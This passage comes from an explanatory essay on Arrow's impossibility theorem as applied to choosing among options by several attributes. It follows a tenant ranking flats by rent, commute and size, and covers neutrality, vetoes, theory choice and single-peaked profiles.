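Suppose she puts A above C. She has then put rent ahead of commute on one pair, and the proof shows that she must do so on every pair. To see why this includes A and B, imagine that C's landlord cuts the rent to 950 euros and a new bus line cuts the journey to 10 minutes. A still ranks above C, because A still has the lower rent and C the shorter commute (IIA). C now ranks above B, because it is now cheaper and closer (dominance). So A ranks above B (transitivity). The rents and commutes of A and B have not changed, so A must also rank above B when C has its old rent and journey (IIA). The tenant was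 willing to travel 20 minutes more to save 300 euros, and the rule now requires her to travel 30 minutes more to save 100.

Suppose instead that she ranks C above A, or ranks them level. Since B ranks above C, transitivity requires that B rank above A. She has then favored commute over rent, and commute will decide every other pair too. So ranking A and C level does not treat the two attributes equally. Counting attributes is meant to treat them equally, but it ranks A level with both B and C while ranking B above C, which violates transitivity.

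She is most likely to question the step that keeps A above C after the bus line opens. A is now only 50 euros cheaper and 40 minutes further away, so she has a good reason to change her mind. Her rule can't reverse the ranking, because it uses only the order on each attribute, and that order hasn't changed. A rule that used the actual figures could reverse A and C without using any information about B.

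The second proof in *Arrow's impossibility result* finds the deciding attribute directly. It starts with option a first and option b last on every attribute, so a is first overall. It then moves b to the top of one attribute ranking after another, until b is first on all of them and must be first overall. At some point b overtakes a, and the attribute whose ranking has just changed turns out to decide the overall ranking.

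The tenant can use this to test a rule. Suppose she counts which option is better on more of three attributes. If she improves B on rent, then commute, then size, B overtakes A at commute. If she improves commute first and then rent, B overtakes A at rent. Under a rule that met all four conditions, B would overtake A at the same attribute in any order, so she can tell without finding a cycle that counting breaks one of the conditions.

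### Why the other rules run in circles

Another kind of proof starts from the cycle. *From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow* (D'Antoni, 2025) shows that if a rule satisfies unrestricted domain, dominance and IIA but has no deciding attribute, one can construct a profile for which the rule produces a cycle. The proof assumes that no attribute ranks two options equally.

The method represents a ranking of three options by the answers to three questions: is A above B, is B above C, and is C above A? With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the ranking A, B, C becomes 110. Of the eight possible strings, six represent the possible rankings, and the other two, 111 and 000, represent cycles.

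IIA means that the rule must rank each pair of options using only how the attributes rank that pair. If the rule must also never produce a cycle, dominance forces it to treat all three pairs alike, and to reverse its ranking of a pair whenever every attribute's ranking of that pair reverses. With three attributes, this leaves only 8 of the roughly 10¹⁶⁸ rules that were possible before any conditions. When all three attributes agree, dominance determines the ranking. Otherwise one attribute, which may be rent, commute or size, differs from the other two. In each of these three cases the rule can follow either the one or the two, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rules.

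| What the rule does when attributes disagree | Number of rules | Rankings by rent, commute and size that produce a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Follows one particular attribute | 3 | None |
| Sides with the two | 1 | A, B, C; B, C, A; C, A, B |
| Sides with the one | 1 | The same rankings |
| Goes against one particular attribute | 3 | If it goes against rent: C, B, A; B, C, A; C, A, B |

In the last row, rent ranks B above A but size ranks A above B, so the rule puts A above B. Rent ranks C above B but commute ranks B above C, so the rule puts B above C. All three attributes rank C above A, so the rule must do the same, which creates a cycle. The only rules that never produce a cycle are the three with a deciding attribute.

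With six attributes the list already has more than two billion candidates, too many to check, so D'Antoni uses a general construction. It starts with a prevailing set M that contains no smaller prevailing set. If M has at least two attributes, D'Antoni divides it into two parts. The first part ranks the options A, B, C, the second ranks them C, A, B, and every attribute outside M ranks them B, C, A. All of M ranks A above B, so A beats B. Only the second part ranks C above B, and it cannot prevail because it is only part of M, so B beats C. Likewise, only the first part ranks A above C, so C beats A.

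When seven attributes vote by majority, M can be any four of them. One attribute might rank the options A, B, C, three might rank them C, A, B, and the other three B, C, A. Then A beats B by 4 to 3, B beats C by 4 to 3, and C beats A by 6 to 1. If M is a single attribute that does not decide every comparison, the rule can produce a cycle like the one in the last row of the table.

Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, extend the proof to attributes on which options can be level, by adding a third value to the code. They also prove something stronger. A cycle among three flats might be harmless if a fourth flat beat all of them, since the tenant could simply take the fourth. They show that for some profile the cycle runs through every option, so no option can be in first place. Three attributes are enough to do this to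 four flats:

- by rent: A, B, C, D
- by commute: B, C, D, A
- by size: D, A, C, B

If she counts attributes, A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, each by two attributes to one. These proofs guarantee at least one bad profile, but they don't show that cycles are common. With three flats, three attributes and no ties, counting attributes produces a cycle in 12 of the 216 possible profiles. *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (2026) treats a cyclic profile as a failure of unrestricted domain, because the rule has no acceptable ranking for it.

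Saari argues in *Connecting and Resolving Sen's and Arrow's Theorems* that cycles are hard to avoid, even when every attribute ranking is transitive, because IIA prevents a rule from using that transitivity. For the tenant's first three flats, counting attributes gives A over B, B over C and C over A, each by 2 to 1. The scores would be the same if two attributes each ranked the flats in that cycle and the third ranked them in the opposite cycle. No real attribute, such as rent, ranks flats in a cycle, but looking at one pair at a time can't rule this out.

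### A dictator among attributes

Arrow called a person a dictator if their strict preferences always prevail. A deciding attribute has the same formal power, so the other attributes matter only when options tie on it.

The four conditions put few limits on how the rule ranks options that tie on the deciding attribute. If rent decides, the rule may treat two flats at the same rent level as tied, or it may compare their journeys. It may even prefer the flat with the longer journey. Dominance allows this because it applies only when one flat is better on every attribute, including rent.

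Suppose we strengthen dominance so that an option must rank higher whenever it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. Among flats at the same rent, the theorem then applies again to the remaining attributes, so one of them must decide next, and so on. The result is a *lexicographic* ranking, which works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

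Among people, a dictator is objectionable mainly because everyone else's interests count for so little. Attributes have no interests, so ignoring one, such as the commute, does not wrong it. Even among people, the word "dictator" can mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Zelig, a member of a three-person committee who always adopts the preferences of whoever is nearest. Because the committee votes by majority, Zelig is always on the winning side. He fits Arrow's definition of a dictator although he only follows others.

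An attribute can be in Zelig's position. Suppose the tenant counts rent, deposit and commute, and every landlord asks for a deposit of two months' rent. Rent and deposit always agree and together outvote the commute, so the deposit counts as a deciding attribute although it only repeats the rent. She should stop counting it. This explanation doesn't apply when the domain is unrestricted, because the deciding attribute then also wins in profiles where all the others oppose it.

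A deciding attribute, then, usually gives the tenant a ranking she doesn't agree with. If rent decides, she has to prefer a flat at 999 euros and 90 minutes to one at 1,000 euros and 10 minutes. In one way this is worse than a dictatorship, because a dictator's ranking is at least somebody's considered view, while hardly anyone, on reflection, would rank flats by rent to the last euro.

Letting one attribute decide is sometimes reasonable. A wheelchair user may refuse any flat without a step-free entrance, whatever the rent, and a rule that puts access first serves her well. But access has only two levels here, so many flats will tie on it, and rent, commute and size can still decide most comparisons. An attribute with two levels also can't rank three flats strictly, so the domain is no longer unrestricted. If the deciding attribute has fine gradations, such as rent in euros, ties are rarer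 and the other attributes decide far fewer comparisons.

Plott, Little and Parks (1975), in *Individual Choice when Objects have "Ordinal" Properties*, applied this kind of reasoning to one person's choices. They combined postulates about the physical nature of objects, which have "qualitative" or "ordinal" properties, with postulates about how an individual chooses, including a law of transitivity. They concluded, in what they call "very loose terms", that one characteristic alone must then dictate the choice, and that the underlying preference is lexicographic in one of the ordinal properties.

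May found that preferences based on several criteria can form cycles. Two decades later, Plott and colleagues found that requiring transitivity leaves a single property dominant.

Neither description has to fit the tenant. Earlier she looked at all the figures and settled on the order C, A, B. This matches the order by size, but one match doesn't make size a deciding attribute, just as being on the winning side in one election doesn't make a voter a dictator. If she would move C to last place at a rent of 2,500 euros, as the couple might, her preferences can be transitive both before and after the rise without being lexicographic, because she considers the amount of rent as well as how the options rank on it.

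## Whether attributes can stand in for voters

The proof for rent and commute relied on an invented rent cut and an invented bus line. The tenant could object that her method only has to rank the flats that exist, with their actual rents and journeys. If she is right, she can drop unrestricted domain, and the theorem no longer rules out her method.

For voters, Arrow had a reason to require that the method cover every profile of preferences. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, people's preferences depend on tastes and values that could have been different, and we look for a method before we know what they are. If we don't want to assume anything about them, we can't rule out any profile. Arrow accepted that the requirement lapses when we do know something. For example, people who care only about their own slice of a pie will never prefer a smaller one, so a rule for dividing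 pies needn't allow for that preference.

### Rankings that could not have been different

The philosopher Susan Hurley raised the tenant's objection in *Supervenience and the possibility of coherence* (1985) and returned to the problem in 1989. She was writing about practical deliberation, with moral values in place of voters. A person can come to rank the same alternatives differently, but according to the encyclopedia's summary, Hurley held that a moral criterion can rank them in only one way and cannot "change its mind". Suppose a doctor can tell a patient a painful truth or a comforting lie. Telling the truth is necessarily more honest, so a method for weighing honesty against kindness never has to deal with a profile in which the lie is the more honest of the two.

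Whether the same holds for flats depends on what counts as the same flat. If an option is a complete description, as in consumer theory, its rent is part of that description, so the order of the options by rent can't change. If an option is the flat at a particular address, its rent could easily have been lower. Its size is harder to change because that would require building work.

Hurley's point is also weaker where a ranking is fixed but unknown. Anyone who understands the doctor's alternatives knows which is more honest, whereas an address doesn't tell the tenant the rent. If she picks her method when all she has is three addresses, then for all she knows the flats could come in any order by rent. Arrow's reason then applies to her as it does to someone organising an election. (Votes are fixed too once people have cast them, and we still want to settle the counting method beforehand.)

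The encyclopedia mentions two reasons to consider several profiles even when everybody's preferences are known. Serge Kolm suggested in 1996 that to justify a procedure we may need to look at what it would do with other preferences. Also, anyone worried about errors in the input will want to know which ones would change the result. If B's 20-minute journey turns out to take 35 minutes in the rush hour, C ranks above B on commute, and the tenant's method should be able to handle that change. These are reasons to allow for many profiles, but not all. For example, no likely error would make a 45-square-metre flat larger than a 70-square-metre one.

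### Labels for different flats

The tenant might also want one method for her whole search. She could then treat x, y and z as labels, such as "the first flat on today's list", which stand for A, B and C on Monday and for three other flats on Thursday. The order of the labels by rent can then change even if no flat's rent does, and in a long search almost any profile might turn up.

The encyclopedia describes this as a nonstandard reading of Arrow's framework. Unrestricted domain requires variety in the preferences over a given set of alternatives, and a rule can meet it even if there are only two alternatives. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson considered the labels reading in 2006 and quickly set it aside. According to the encyclopedia, one may interpret a theorem's symbols in any way one likes, but this reading would make nonsense of some of the later theory.

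Nobody needs it in elections, where the candidates change every time. The encyclopedia points out that if no good method exists for voting even once, with fixed candidates and voters, then presumably none exists for repeated use. The tenant can't use that argument, because she doubts that the theorem applies to one fixed set of flats.

Morreau (2013), in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, shows that the labels reading makes unrestricted domain easier to meet, since each profile only has to fit some options or other, but makes IIA more demanding. Suppose we compare one pair of flats on Monday and a different pair on Thursday. On Monday the first flat is 100 euros cheaper than the second and 30 minutes further away. On Thursday the first flat is 300 euros cheaper and one minute further away. On both days rent favours the first label and commute favours the second, so IIA on the labels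 reading requires the same verdict. The standard reading does not require this, because the flats are different.

So someone who accepted IIA for a fixed set of flats has not agreed to this stronger condition. Morreau would rather keep Arrow's framework unchanged and call the condition by its usual name, neutrality, which then needs its own defence.

### One fixed list

With neutrality, an impossibility can arise even if no ranking ever changes. Economists reached this result through a dispute about voters. Ian Little objected in 1952 that if people's tastes change, we have "a new world and a new order", and the new social ordering need not resemble the old one in any particular way. Paul Samuelson also argued that welfare economics needs a social ordering for only one profile. Arrow's theorem does not limit this approach, because IIA compares results for different profiles, and every ranking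 satisfies it if there is only one profile.

In 1976 Robert Parks, and independently Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, proved impossibility theorems for a single profile. According to the encyclopedia, they replaced IIA with a neutrality condition that works within one profile. For attributes it reads:

For any options x, y, z and w, if every attribute ranks x against y the same way it ranks z against w, the overall ranking must also rank x against y the same way it ranks z against w.

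The two pairs may share an option. The tenant's original three flats are enough to show what the condition does if she looks only at rent and commute:

| Pair | Rent | Commute |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A is 100 euros cheaper | B is 30 minutes closer |
| A and C | A is 300 euros cheaper | C is 20 minutes closer |
| B and C | B is 200 euros cheaper | B is 10 minutes closer |

In the first two rows, A is better on rent and worse on commute, so neutrality requires A to rank the same way against B and C. A can't tie with both, because B and C would then tie with each other, and dominance puts B above C. If A ranks above both, the overall order is A, B, C, which is the order by rent. If A ranks below both, the overall order is B, C, A, which is the order by commute. Either way, the overall order matches the order on one attribute, and this time the argument didn't require lowering any rent.

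Without neutrality, the tenant can instead decide that saving 300 euros is worth 20 extra minutes of travel but saving 100 euros isn't worth 30. She then ranks B first, A second and C last. This ranking is complete and transitive and respects dominance. Neither attribute decides every comparison, since she prefers B to A despite A's lower rent, and A to C despite C's shorter commute. IIA compares rankings across profiles, so she can't violate it with only one. Her ranking therefore meets all of Arrow's conditions on this one profile.

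### Where the variety comes from

Two attributes and three flats make an unusually easy case. For more attributes the list has to be *rich*, which means, for a single profile, that every possible pattern of three options on the attributes occurs somewhere on it. Morreau proves that if the options are rich in this sense and the number of attributes is finite, any rule that is neutral and respects dominance has a deciding attribute. (He also assumes, as Arrow does, that the overall ranking is complete and transitive.)

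His proof can be followed with rent, commute and size. Find four pairs of flats on the list, and call the flats in each pair X and Y:

| Pair | X is better on | Y is better on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Rent, commute, size |
| 2 | Rent | Commute, size |
| 3 | Rent, commute | Size |
| 4 | Rent, commute, size | Nothing |

By dominance, Y ranks above X in pair 1 and X ranks above Y in pair 4. Going down the table, there must be a first pair in which Y no longer ranks above X. Suppose it is pair 3, where X gains the advantage on commute. Then commute decides everything:

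1. Take any two flats F and H with F closer to work, whatever their rents and sizes.
2. Find a flat G that is cheaper than both, smaller than both, and between them on commute.
3. G is better than F on rent only. This is the pattern of pair 2, so F ranks above G (neutrality).
4. G is better than H on rent and commute but not on size. This is the pattern of pair 3, so G ranks at least as high as H (neutrality).
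5. F therefore ranks above H (transitivity).

There may be no suitable G for these particular flats, but a rich list will contain one for some other pair that the attributes rank in the same way. By neutrality, the result for that pair also holds for F and H. If Y had stopped winning at pair 2 or pair 4 instead, the same steps would show that rent or size decides.

Without ties, there are 36 patterns of three options on three attributes. Ten flats already make 120 groups of three, so a city's listings could well include all 36 patterns. But some may be missing if the attributes tend to be correlated. For instance, if a larger flat always costs more, the ranking by size is the reverse of the ranking by rent, and most of the patterns never occur.

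In a single profile, an attribute may match the overall ranking by coincidence, as size matches the tenant's earlier order C, A, B. Aanund Hylland made the same point about dictators in 1986. Coincidence is less likely on a varied list of several hundred flats, where the larger flat would have to rank higher even when it was worse on everything else.

### When two pairs deserve different treatment

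Neutrality therefore needs a justification, and among people it often has none. The encyclopedia gives the example of a rich Peter and a poor Paul. Paul prefers that a little be taken from Peter for Paul's benefit, and Peter prefers that it not be. The same would be true if Paul were rich and Peter poor. Because the pattern of preferences is the same in both cases, a neutral rule that favors giving to the poor must also favor giving to the rich. Samuelson ridiculed the single-profile condition in 1977 with a similar example about chocolate.

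For the tenant, neutrality means that the amounts never matter. If she would accept 20 extra minutes to save 300 euros, she must also accept two extra hours to save one euro. She can read the amounts in the advertisements, so she has no reason to accept neutrality. Morreau rejects it for a different reason, which is that the importance of a criterion can depend on the kind of thing one is comparing. He sees no reason why fit to the data and simplicity should have the same relative importance in ecology as in physics. The tenant might care less about size when she compares holiday flats than when she compares homes.

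The condition makes more sense when she has only rankings and the options are of one kind. Suppose a friend tells her only that one flat is cheaper and another closer, and later says the same of two other flats. If she prefers the cheaper flat the first time and the closer one the second, she can't point to any difference between the cases. Morreau suggests that, within suitable limits, neutrality is part of what makes a method of choosing principled. It might matter, for example, to a housing association that has to justify its decisions to applicants.

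Even then she could use the flats' positions in each ranking, which are also ordinal information. Rank sums for the three flats on rent and commute give B 5 points, A 4 and C 3, the same order she chose by weighing euros against minutes. Rank sums break neutrality because A is one place ahead of B on rent but two places ahead of C. The two orders agree here by luck, since positions in a ranking don't measure differences in euros or minutes.

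### Engineering design

Engineers compare designs on weight, cost and strength, much as the tenant compares flats on rent and commute, and they have disagreed for decades about whether Arrow's theorem applies to them. Scott and Antonsson (1999), in *Arrow's Theorem and Engineering Design Decision Making*, concluded that it has "only indirect application" to engineering design. Gaertner (2018), in *Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem*, sets out their reasons. Engineering variables almost always have an external scale, such as kilograms, and nearly every requirement is for less of something, more of it, or a value close to a target. Designs must also stay within limits, such as the stress at which a part breaks. According to Scott and Antonsson, such criteria are commonly single-peaked, meaning that designs get steadily worse on either side of an ideal point, so the criteria do not vary as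 freely as voters' opinions.

Maarten Franssen took the opposite view in 2005. As Gaertner reports, he held that the theorem applies directly, both to a single engineer with several criteria and to a team whose members have their own preferences, because both problems have the same structure as Arrow's. He did point out that voters normally count equally, while criteria seldom do. That difference doesn't help Scott and Antonsson, since none of Arrow's conditions requires voters to count equally. They also rejected escaping the theorem by letting one criterion decide, which they called irrational.

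Gaertner tests their claim about scales with four designs, a, b, c and d, in order of increasing power:

| Criterion | Order, best first |
|---|---|
| Weight (less is better) | a, b, c, d |
| Power to weight (more is better) | c, b, d, a |
| Cost (less is better) | d, a, b, c |

Counting the criteria on which each design wins produces a cycle, even though each criterion has an external scale on which more is always better or always worse. Design a beats b on weight and cost, b beats d on weight and power to weight, and d beats a on power to weight and cost. Single-peakedness would rule this out only if the criteria's rankings were all single-peaked along one common ordering of the designs, and separate scales don't guarantee that. The tenant's first three flats are another example, with criteria measured in euros, minutes and square metres.

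Franssen's side is stronger on this argument. Whether that matters to an engineer depends on what the method is for. Someone with four finished designs has one profile, and can rank them in any way that makes sense for those four. A firm that wants a standing procedure needs one that works for designs nobody has drawn yet, and the external scales don't restrict which profiles those designs will produce. In 2002 Clive Dym and colleagues recommended such a procedure, a chart of pairwise comparisons, which violates IIA because it is equivalent to a rank sum.

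But the scales help Scott and Antonsson's case in a way unrelated to the domain. An engineer who knows that one bracket is three kilograms lighter than another and costs 400 euros more has more information than two rankings, and can ask whether saving three kilograms is worth 400 euros. The decisive premise is that the procedure may use only the order of the designs on each criterion. A firm that restricts its procedure in this way faces the same problem as the tenant with her rankings. If the procedure also uses the measurements, and can compare gains on one criterion with losses on another, Arrow's result no longer covers it.

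### Choosing between scientific theories

Philosophers of science have examined more closely which profiles can arise. Thomas Kuhn named five criteria for a good theory (accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness) and held that no neutral algorithm can combine them. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, takes him to mean that many algorithms are acceptable and there is no way to single one out. Okasha treats each criterion as an individual who ranks the theories, and argues that all of Arrow's conditions are reasonable in this setting. If so, the problem is worse than Kuhn thought, because no acceptable algorithm exists.

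Okasha had few objections to unrestricted domain. He allowed that some profiles would be impossible if, for example, every gain in simplicity reduced accuracy, but he doubted that such trade-offs always exist. He also considered ranking theories by their fit to the data and using other criteria only to break ties, as a strict empiricist might. But data contain errors, and a theory with enough adjustable parameters can fit those errors too and then predict new data badly. Morreau agrees with him about this.

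They disagreed about the domain. Morreau built a small model in which theories are sets of possible worlds and a theory is as complex as the simplest world it allows. A theory's fit depends on the data, which could have been different, but its simplicity depends only on the theory itself, so the theories can be ordered by simplicity in only one way. Logic also limits how they can be ordered by fit. For example, every straight line is a parabola with one parameter set to zero, so the best parabola can never fit the data worse than the best line.

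These restrictions exclude nearly all of the 2,236,627,849 profiles in an unrestricted domain for seven theories and two criteria. In Morreau's example, at most 511 can arise, one for each possible body of data. Most versions of Arrow's theorem with weaker domain conditions still require three options that the criteria can rank in every way, and no three theories meet that requirement if their order by simplicity never varies.

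Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, conceded most of this. He had some doubts about whether a theory's simplicity is fixed, because it is hard to say how much a theory can change and still be the same theory. If "Darwinian theory" names a line of ideas that descend from Darwin, as David Hull argued, the theory can change a good deal. But Okasha was inclined to accept Morreau's view of simplicity, and he also rejected the labels reading. He objected that Morreau had dismissed the threat too soon, because Arrow's conditions can also conflict on a restricted domain and Morreau had not produced a rule that met them on this one.

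When one attribute is fixed and the other can vary, a rule can satisfy all of Arrow's conditions except unrestricted domain. Suppose the tenant is ranking three flats whose sizes are fixed, with C largest, A next and B smallest, while their rents could come in any order. Her rule always puts C first and ranks A and B by rent. The resulting ranking is always transitive. It respects dominance because no flat is larger than C, so none can beat C on both attributes, and A and B are ranked by rent. IIA holds because the order of any two flats never depends on the third. Neither attribute dictates the ranking, since C comes first even when it is the most expensive, and B ranks above A whenever it is cheaper, despite being smaller. The same method works for any number of flats.

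This is a terrible rule, because C would stay first even at 5,000 euros a month. Okasha reports a related finding by the economist John Weymark, who showed by example that suitable rules exist when both criteria rank the theories without ties. But Weymark also found that, among any three theories, a single criterion always decides the ranking of at least one pair. Dropping unrestricted domain removes the contradiction, but it doesn't provide a sensible way to weigh one criterion against another.

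The tenant's rule also violates neutrality. When the smaller flat is cheaper, size wins if the larger flat is C, and rent wins if the larger flat is A. Morreau's own model has twelve theories and 52 bodies of data. The order by simplicity is fixed, but every pattern of three theories on the two criteria occurs somewhere. Any neutral rule for these theories that respects dominance must let one criterion decide. Morreau leaves open whether the theories that scientists actually compare are this varied.

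Once Okasha had given up unrestricted domain for fixed criteria, he and Morreau were close to agreement, and neutrality became the most important premise. Neutrality is hard to defend for statistical models, because a statistician can see how much better the parabola fits and may want a large improvement before giving up the line. It is more plausible where nobody has such figures. Morreau's example is Darwin's theory around 1859, which had a vague notion of fitness and no account of heredity, so nobody could say exactly how simple it was or how well it fitted the evidence. Kuhn believed that in the historically important cases scientists knew only how the theories ranked on each criterion. Boyer-Kassem's *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading* (2026) continues the wider debate.

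## Rules that use only attribute rankings, and how they fail

Someone who has only rankings, or a firm that has decided to use nothing else, still needs a method. By Arrow's theorem, any ordinal method that works for every profile must give up one of the other conditions, but one can choose which. Four simple rules each give up something different. Here is what they do with the tenant's first three flats, which come in the order A, B, C by rent, B, C, A by commute and C, A, B by size:

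| Rule | Result for the three flats | What the rule gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Count the attributes that favour each option | A above B, B above C, C above A | Transitivity |
| Rank sum | All three tie on 6 points | Arrow's IIA |
| Go by rent, then commute, then size | A, B, C | Rent becomes a deciding attribute |
| Rank an option above another only if it is better on every attribute | No pair ranked | Completeness |

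### From counting to adding points

Counting attributes and the rank sum are closely related, because both use the number of attributes on which one flat beats another. On each attribute, a flat gets one point plus one for each flat it beats. A therefore gets three points for the three attributes and three more for its wins, two against B and one against C. B and C also have three wins each, so all three flats have 6 points. The rank sum can't produce a cycle, because it combines a flat's wins over all its rivals into a single number. But A's position relative to B now depends partly on how each of them does against C, which is why flats D and E could reverse the order of A and B.

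Klimenko (2015), in *Intransitivity in Theory and in the Real World*, proves that any repair of this kind has the same flaw. Scoring each option by its average result against a reference set always turns a cyclic preference into a transitive ranking, but at least two options will change places when the reference set changes. Suppose the tenant scores A and C against B alone. A beats B and C loses to it, so A ranks above C. If she scores them against C alone, A loses and C scores zero against itself, so C ranks above A.

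Klimenko doesn't regard this as irrational, and points out that a buyer may have a sensible reference set in mind, such as popular models rather than the ones in the shop. Using a reference set like this gives a tenant some protection against a letting agent who adds flats to a list. But she still has to decide which flats to put in it, and her ranking of A and B can depend on that choice.

Comparing flats one attribute at a time avoids both problems. It always gives a transitive ranking, and adding a third flat never changes the order of the other two. It also takes little work, since she only has to look up commutes when the rents are equal. But, as described earlier, a one-euro difference in rent outweighs any difference in commute.

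Dominance alone is the most cautious of the four rules. The tenant can cross D off her list, since A is cheaper and closer, but the rule won't shorten the list much further. If flats were ranked independently and at random on three attributes, the chance that one flat of a pair was better on all three would be 2 × (1/2)³, or one in four. With five attributes it would be one in 16, and with ten it would be one in 512. In a real housing market the chance is probably lower, because larger and more central flats usually cost more.

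### When being level is not transitive

The tenant could treat the undecided pairs as level instead of leaving them unranked. By rent and commute alone, B would then rank above C, and A would be level with both. This comparison is complete, and strict preference is transitive, because if x is better than y on every attribute and y is better than z on every attribute, then x is better than z on every attribute. But being level is not transitive, since C is level with A and A is level with B, yet B ranks above C.

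Economists call such a comparison *quasi-transitive*. Sen proved in 1969 that a rule can meet all of Arrow's other conditions if the overall comparison only has to be quasi-transitive. The rule just described is the standard example. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sen did not expect many people to find his rule attractive.

There is still a good reason to accept the weaker requirement. When the tenant compared her first three flats in a knockout, the winner depended on which two she compared first. Charles Plott showed in 1973 that transitive strict preference is enough to prevent this, as long as she keeps every flat that nothing in its group beats. If she starts with A and C, she keeps both, then drops C when she adds B. If she starts with B and C, she keeps only B, then adds A. She ends with A and B either way.

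But very few rules become available. Gibbard (2014), in *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma*, a proof that dates from 1969, was a reply to Frederic Schick, who had questioned whether rational social indifference has to be transitive. Gibbard proved that every rule meeting the remaining conditions is a "liberum veto oligarchy". (The liberum veto allowed a single deputy to block the parliament of Poland–Lithuania.) For attributes, this means that there is some group O with two powers:

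- If every attribute in O ranks x above y, then x ranks above y overall.
- If even one attribute in O ranks x above y, then y cannot rank above x overall.

The proof can reuse part of the proof of Arrow's theorem. A set of attributes that prevails on one pair of options is still decisive on every pair, because that step requires only that strict preferences be transitive. The step that divides a decisive set until one attribute is left no longer works, because it relied on a comparison in which two options might be tied.

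Instead, take two decisive sets, G and H, and this profile:

| Attributes | Ranking |
|---|---|
| In both G and H | a, b, c |
| In G only | c, a, b |
| In H only | b, c, a |
| In neither | c, b, a |

Every attribute in G ranks a above b, so a P b. Every attribute in H ranks b above c, so b P c. Strict preference is transitive, so a P c. But only the attributes in both sets rank a above c, so those attributes prevail on this pair and are decisive on every pair. (The two sets must overlap, because otherwise every attribute would rank c above a, and dominance would require c P a.) If we keep taking overlaps, we reach a smallest decisive set, O, which is part of every other decisive set.

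We still have to show that each attribute in O has a veto. Suppose rent is in O and ranks x above y, but y P x. We add a third option z, between x and y on rent and last on everything else, without changing how any attribute ranks x against y. Then y P x still holds by IIA, and x P z by dominance, so y P z. Rent ranks z above y and every other attribute ranks y above z, so the other attributes form a decisive set. This is impossible if rent belongs to every decisive set.

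If O contains only one attribute, that attribute is a deciding attribute. If O contains all of them, the rule ranks one option above another only when the second is not better on any attribute. O might also contain some attributes but not others, such as rent and commute but not size. Size would then not affect how the rule ranks two flats unless they had the same rent or the same commute.

### What a veto means for a buyer

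A veto is weaker than the power to decide. When rent decided, the tenant had to prefer a flat at 999 euros with a 90-minute commute to one at 1,000 euros with a 10-minute commute. If rent and commute each have a veto instead, the two flats rank equally, so she may choose the second but can't rank it higher. One extra euro of rent is enough to prevent that, however short the commute.

Here "level" means only that the rule doesn't rank the two flats, not that she finds them equally good. If she did, a small improvement to either should make it the better one. But the flats stay level if the landlord of the first takes another 50 euros off the rent, and they would also be level if the second were next door to her office. Calling such pairs level makes the comparison formally complete, but she learns no more than she did when they were unranked.

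A veto, like a deciding attribute, can suit the wheelchair user, because most flats on a sensible shortlist will tie on step-free access. But a veto for rent in euros would apply to almost every pair of flats.

Decision analysts have run into the same difficulty with *outranking methods*, which put one option above another if the attributes in its favour are important enough together and no other attribute is too strongly against it. Bouyssou's *On some properties of outranking relations based on a concordance-discordance principle* shows that if the set of options is rich enough, requiring such a method to have "nice" transitivity properties always leads to a "somewhat unappealing" distribution of power among the attributes. Judging whether an attribute is too strongly against an option also requires more information than how the options rank on that attribute.

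A buyer could ask for even less, only that strict preference never run in a circle. *Escaping Arrow's Theorem* (Holliday and Kelley 2022) reviews several theorems which show that vetoes remain a problem. The simplest, by Blau and Deb (1977), assumes IIA, equal treatment of the options, and that extra support never harms an option. If the attributes are then divided into no more groups than there are options, at least one group has a veto when its members agree. With three flats and three attributes, each group can be a single attribute, so some attribute has a veto by itself.

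When there are many attributes and few flats, a rule can avoid cycles without requiring every attribute to agree. With m options, it can rank x above y only if more than (m − 1)/m of the attributes that separate them favour x. For three flats and seven attributes, that means five of the seven. A cycle would need five attributes to support each of its three steps, or 15 supporting comparisons in total. But each attribute's ranking can support at most two of the three steps, so seven rankings supply at most 14.

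The majority this rule requires rises with the number of flats, so the rule soon stops being useful. With seven attributes, five must favour A over B to rank A higher when there are three flats, and six must when there are four. With seven flats, all seven attributes must agree, so any one of them can again veto a ranking. The rule meets Arrow's IIA for any fixed set of flats, but it isn't menu independent.

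Holliday and Kelley prefer to relax IIA a little as well. They argue that A's *advantage* over B should depend only on how those two compare, but that the *standard* it has to meet may depend on the rest of the profile. Suppose three attributes rank the flats A, B, C, then B, A, C, then A, B, C again. A beats B by two to one, which is enough to rank A first because the comparisons form no cycle. In the tenant's original profile, A also beats B by two to one, but B beats C and C beats A by the same margin. Any rule that avoids cycles and treats all flats and all attributes alike must then leave the three flats level or unranked, so the same advantage can't be enough to rank A above B.

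Split Cycle, a voting method that fits their account, ignores the narrowest win in every cycle. In the earlier example with seven attributes, A beat B and B beat C by 4 to 3, while C beat A by 6 to 1. Dropping the two 4-to-3 wins leaves C above A and B unranked against both. Split Cycle breaks IIA, but less badly than the rank sum does. If two profiles rank A and B the same way on every attribute, no rule of this type can put A above B in one and B above A in the other. A letting agent who added a third flat might cancel A's lead over B but could not put B ahead.

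### Rankings with a single peak

Cycles are impossible if the attribute rankings are similar enough in the right way. Suppose the tenant is considering three other flats:

| Flat | Location | Rent | Commute | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | City centre | 1,400 euros | 10 minutes | 40 square metres |
| L | Inner suburb | 1,100 euros | 25 minutes | 65 square metres |
| M | Edge of the city | 800 euros | 50 minutes | 55 square metres |

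In order of distance from the centre, the flats are K, L and M. Commute is best at K and gets worse with distance. Rent is best at M and gets worse towards the centre. Size is best at L and is worse at K and M. A profile is *single-peaked* if one can arrange the options in a line so that, on every attribute, they get steadily worse in either direction from the best option. The same line has to work for every attribute.

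With three options and no ties, this condition holds exactly when at least one option is never last. Here L is never last. Each of the tenant's first three flats came last on some attribute, so no arrangement of them along a line meets the condition.

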